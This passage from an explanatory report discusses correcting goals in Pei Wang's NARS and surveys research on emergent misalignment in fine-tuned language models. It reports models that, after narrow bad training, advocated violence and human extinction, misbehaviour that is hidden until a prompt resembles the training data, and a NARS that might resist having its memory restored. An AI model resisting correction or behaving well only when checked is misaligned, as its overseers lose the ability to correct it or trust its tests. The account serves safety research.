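Wang expects a later version of NARS to be able to report on itself. According to *NARS in the Future*, it could answer "What are you thinking?" based on what is actually happening inside it, whereas many chatbots answer as people usually would. But he says its view of itself will be incomplete, because it will not observe many of its own processes and will have beliefs that it cannot trace back to the evidence for them. An engineer with direct access to its memory would see more than the system could report, though some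 of the evidence may already be gone.

### Correcting a system that has gone wrong

An operator can give a NARS a new goal at any time, and its design gives older goals no special protection. A new input goal normally starts with a higher priority than a derived one, so the system is likely to consider it soon. Whether the new goal changes what the system does depends on the evidence for the older goal.

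With a threshold of 0.8, the rule for acting on a desire reduces to a simple condition:

$$w^+ > 4w^- + 1.5,$$

where $w^+$ is the evidence in favour of the action and $w^-$ the evidence against it. One piece of evidence against an action therefore cancels four pieces in favour. Suppose a robot has no opinion about docking, and its user tells it once, at the default strength of nine pieces of evidence, not to dock. If the user later changes their mind, the robot will need more than 37.5 pieces of evidence in favour. The user would have to enter the goal of docking five times, assuming that the earlier instruction does not fade.

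A high threshold thus makes a NARS easier to stop than to restart. This is useful when the danger comes from something the robot is doing, but not when it comes from inaction, for example if a user once told the robot to leave a fire door closed and now urgently needs it open. Long experience can also overcome this bias towards stopping. After 28 independent derivations of the docking goal, the robot would have about 68 pieces of evidence in favour of docking, enough to outweigh a single instruction not to dock.

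A user who forbids docking leaves the robot's reasons for docking in place, so it may look for another way to charge. The user can instead tell the robot that docking no longer charges it. This correction prevents new derivations from the old belief but doesn't remove the desire to dock that has already accumulated.

The operator has a more drastic option because, as Wang points out, memory can be copied. If the makers saved the robot's memory at the end of its education, they could restore that copy and remove every goal the robot has acquired since then. The robot would also forget everything useful it had learned in that time, and it might drift the same way again if it returned to the same building. It might also object, because a NARS able to understand the plan could derive a reason to prevent it.

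According to Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity, an agent with a fixed final goal has a reason from the beginning to resist changes to that goal. This is an advantage if its designers got the goal right, because nobody can later talk the agent out of it. If they got it wrong, the agent will resist attempts to correct it. It is easier to correct a bad goal in a NARS, at least while the goal is new, but also easier to corrupt a good one. Wang expects a system that lives among others to pick up goals merely because the others pursue them.

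Readiness to accept new goals therefore helps most when the makers are likely to make mistakes but notice them early and control who can instruct the system. It helps much less if the bad goal has accumulated years of support, or if the system behaves well whenever anyone is checking.

### When a narrow lesson has broad effects

Nobody has educated a NARS on the scale Wang has in mind, but developers routinely teach language models new behaviour by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour far beyond that subject, an effect they called "emergent misalignment".

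*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, describes training the company's GPT-4o model on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code containing security flaws. After this training, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

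The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the experimenters had selected afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

In one control experiment, models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. In another, models trained on the same insecure code also showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions when the user in the training examples had requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The answers in the two insecure-code datasets were identical, so the difference came from what the request implied about the person answering. A tutor who controls every answer a student sees may therefore still teach something unintended through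 the context of those answers.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and also by reinforcement learning in which a grader rewarded the model's own incorrect answers. They argue that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on, and that narrow bad examples strengthen the unpleasant ones. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cause remains contested. Other researchers put more weight on the intent that the data implies, or on the training process itself.

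### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found the effect again. They then trained twelve open models twice each, with different random settings. Only two became misaligned both times, both among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight smaller open models on thirteen training sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Their score is 0 if training changed nothing and 1 if the model became as bad as it could be. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and had no clear relation to model size. Ministral's score may partly reflect damage to its abilities, which also fell. Qwen's may be low because the training method could change only part of its unusual architecture. Each model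 was trained only once on each training set, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

They also found that a single overall rate can hide large differences in behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. Tutors who compared copies by a single exam mark could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

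It may be possible to predict how training will affect a system. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that experimenters could use a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The outcome thus depended partly on the model's state before training, as Wang would expect, but experimenters could measure that state.

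### Remedies that work only on the test

Brief retraining often realigns a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI retrained one on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

Training a model once on good data does not seem to protect it against later bad data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the safe phase seemed to make the model immune to the second risky phase. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again. They conclude that emergent misalignment as a whole is brittle. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona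 Subspace* (2026) argues that the uneven lengths were in Rao and colleagues' own safe answers, not in the data of earlier studies, so the correction removes the apparent immunity but not the misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. In their runs, the models learned most of the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early could have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. The method requires frequent tests during training and is limited by the quality of those tests.

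In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show how tests can fail. They examined several ways of preventing or repairing the damage, first with the standard questions and then with versions changed slightly to resemble the training data. For the insecure-code models, one change was to ask for the answer as Python code. One of the remedies was inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, such as telling the model that it gives wrong answers to trivia questions.

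| Remedy | Misaligned answers, standard questions | When the prompt resembles the training |
|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary conversation (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Train on 10,000 ordinary conversations afterwards (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Have the user request the insecure code for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Inoculation prompt, with wrong answers the model wrote itself (GPT-4.1) | Suppressed | 11.6% |

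Later training on good examples reduced misaligned answers the most but did not eliminate them. The third row also changes how to interpret the original control experiment, because the teaching request had hidden some of the effect in GPT-4.1 instead of preventing it. With the same request, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% to 0.4% of the time.

In one experiment, researchers gave a model recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the other dishes were normal. The model answered ordinary questions well, so an examiner who did not know about the fish would have passed it. But when the researchers asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

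### How far this carries over to NARS

The percentages can't be applied to NARS, because it learns in a different way. Fine-tuning adjusts a very large number of weights together, and the same weights are used in answers on every subject. NARS changes particular statements, and it needs a chain of inferences to get from one subject to another. If the explanation based on characters is right, the effect also depends on the model having already been trained on a huge amount of human writing, including writing about villains. A new NARS has no such characters to draw on, though it might acquire them if its tutors taught it to read, as Wang suggests.

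A NARS could still learn too broad a lesson. Suppose a tutor teaches the robot to clear corridors quickly and praises it whenever it throws the boxes away, without noticing that they belong to other people. By induction, the robot might conclude that disposing of other people's property is a good way to achieve its goals, and apply this in the kitchen. After one lesson the belief would be too weak for the robot to act on, but a hundred similar lessons might make it strong enough. An engineer who thought to look for the belief could find it in the robot's memory and correct it.

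The hidden conditions are the part of this research most relevant to Wang's proposal, because NARS routinely learns conditional beliefs, such as that pressing a button brings food when a light is on. A robot taught with mostly good examples and a few bad ones could therefore behave well in every test room but badly in the one kind of room where the bad examples occurred. Readable beliefs would be an advantage here, because an engineer can search for every belief that leads to a harmful action and inspect its conditions.

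Researchers have to search language models less directly. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI picked out the toxic persona from 2.1 million candidate patterns, already knowing what misbehaviour they were looking for. The pattern gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still passed every behavioural test. Before copying a NARS's memory into other machines, Pei Wang's tutors would need a similar check on what it had learned from each lesson.
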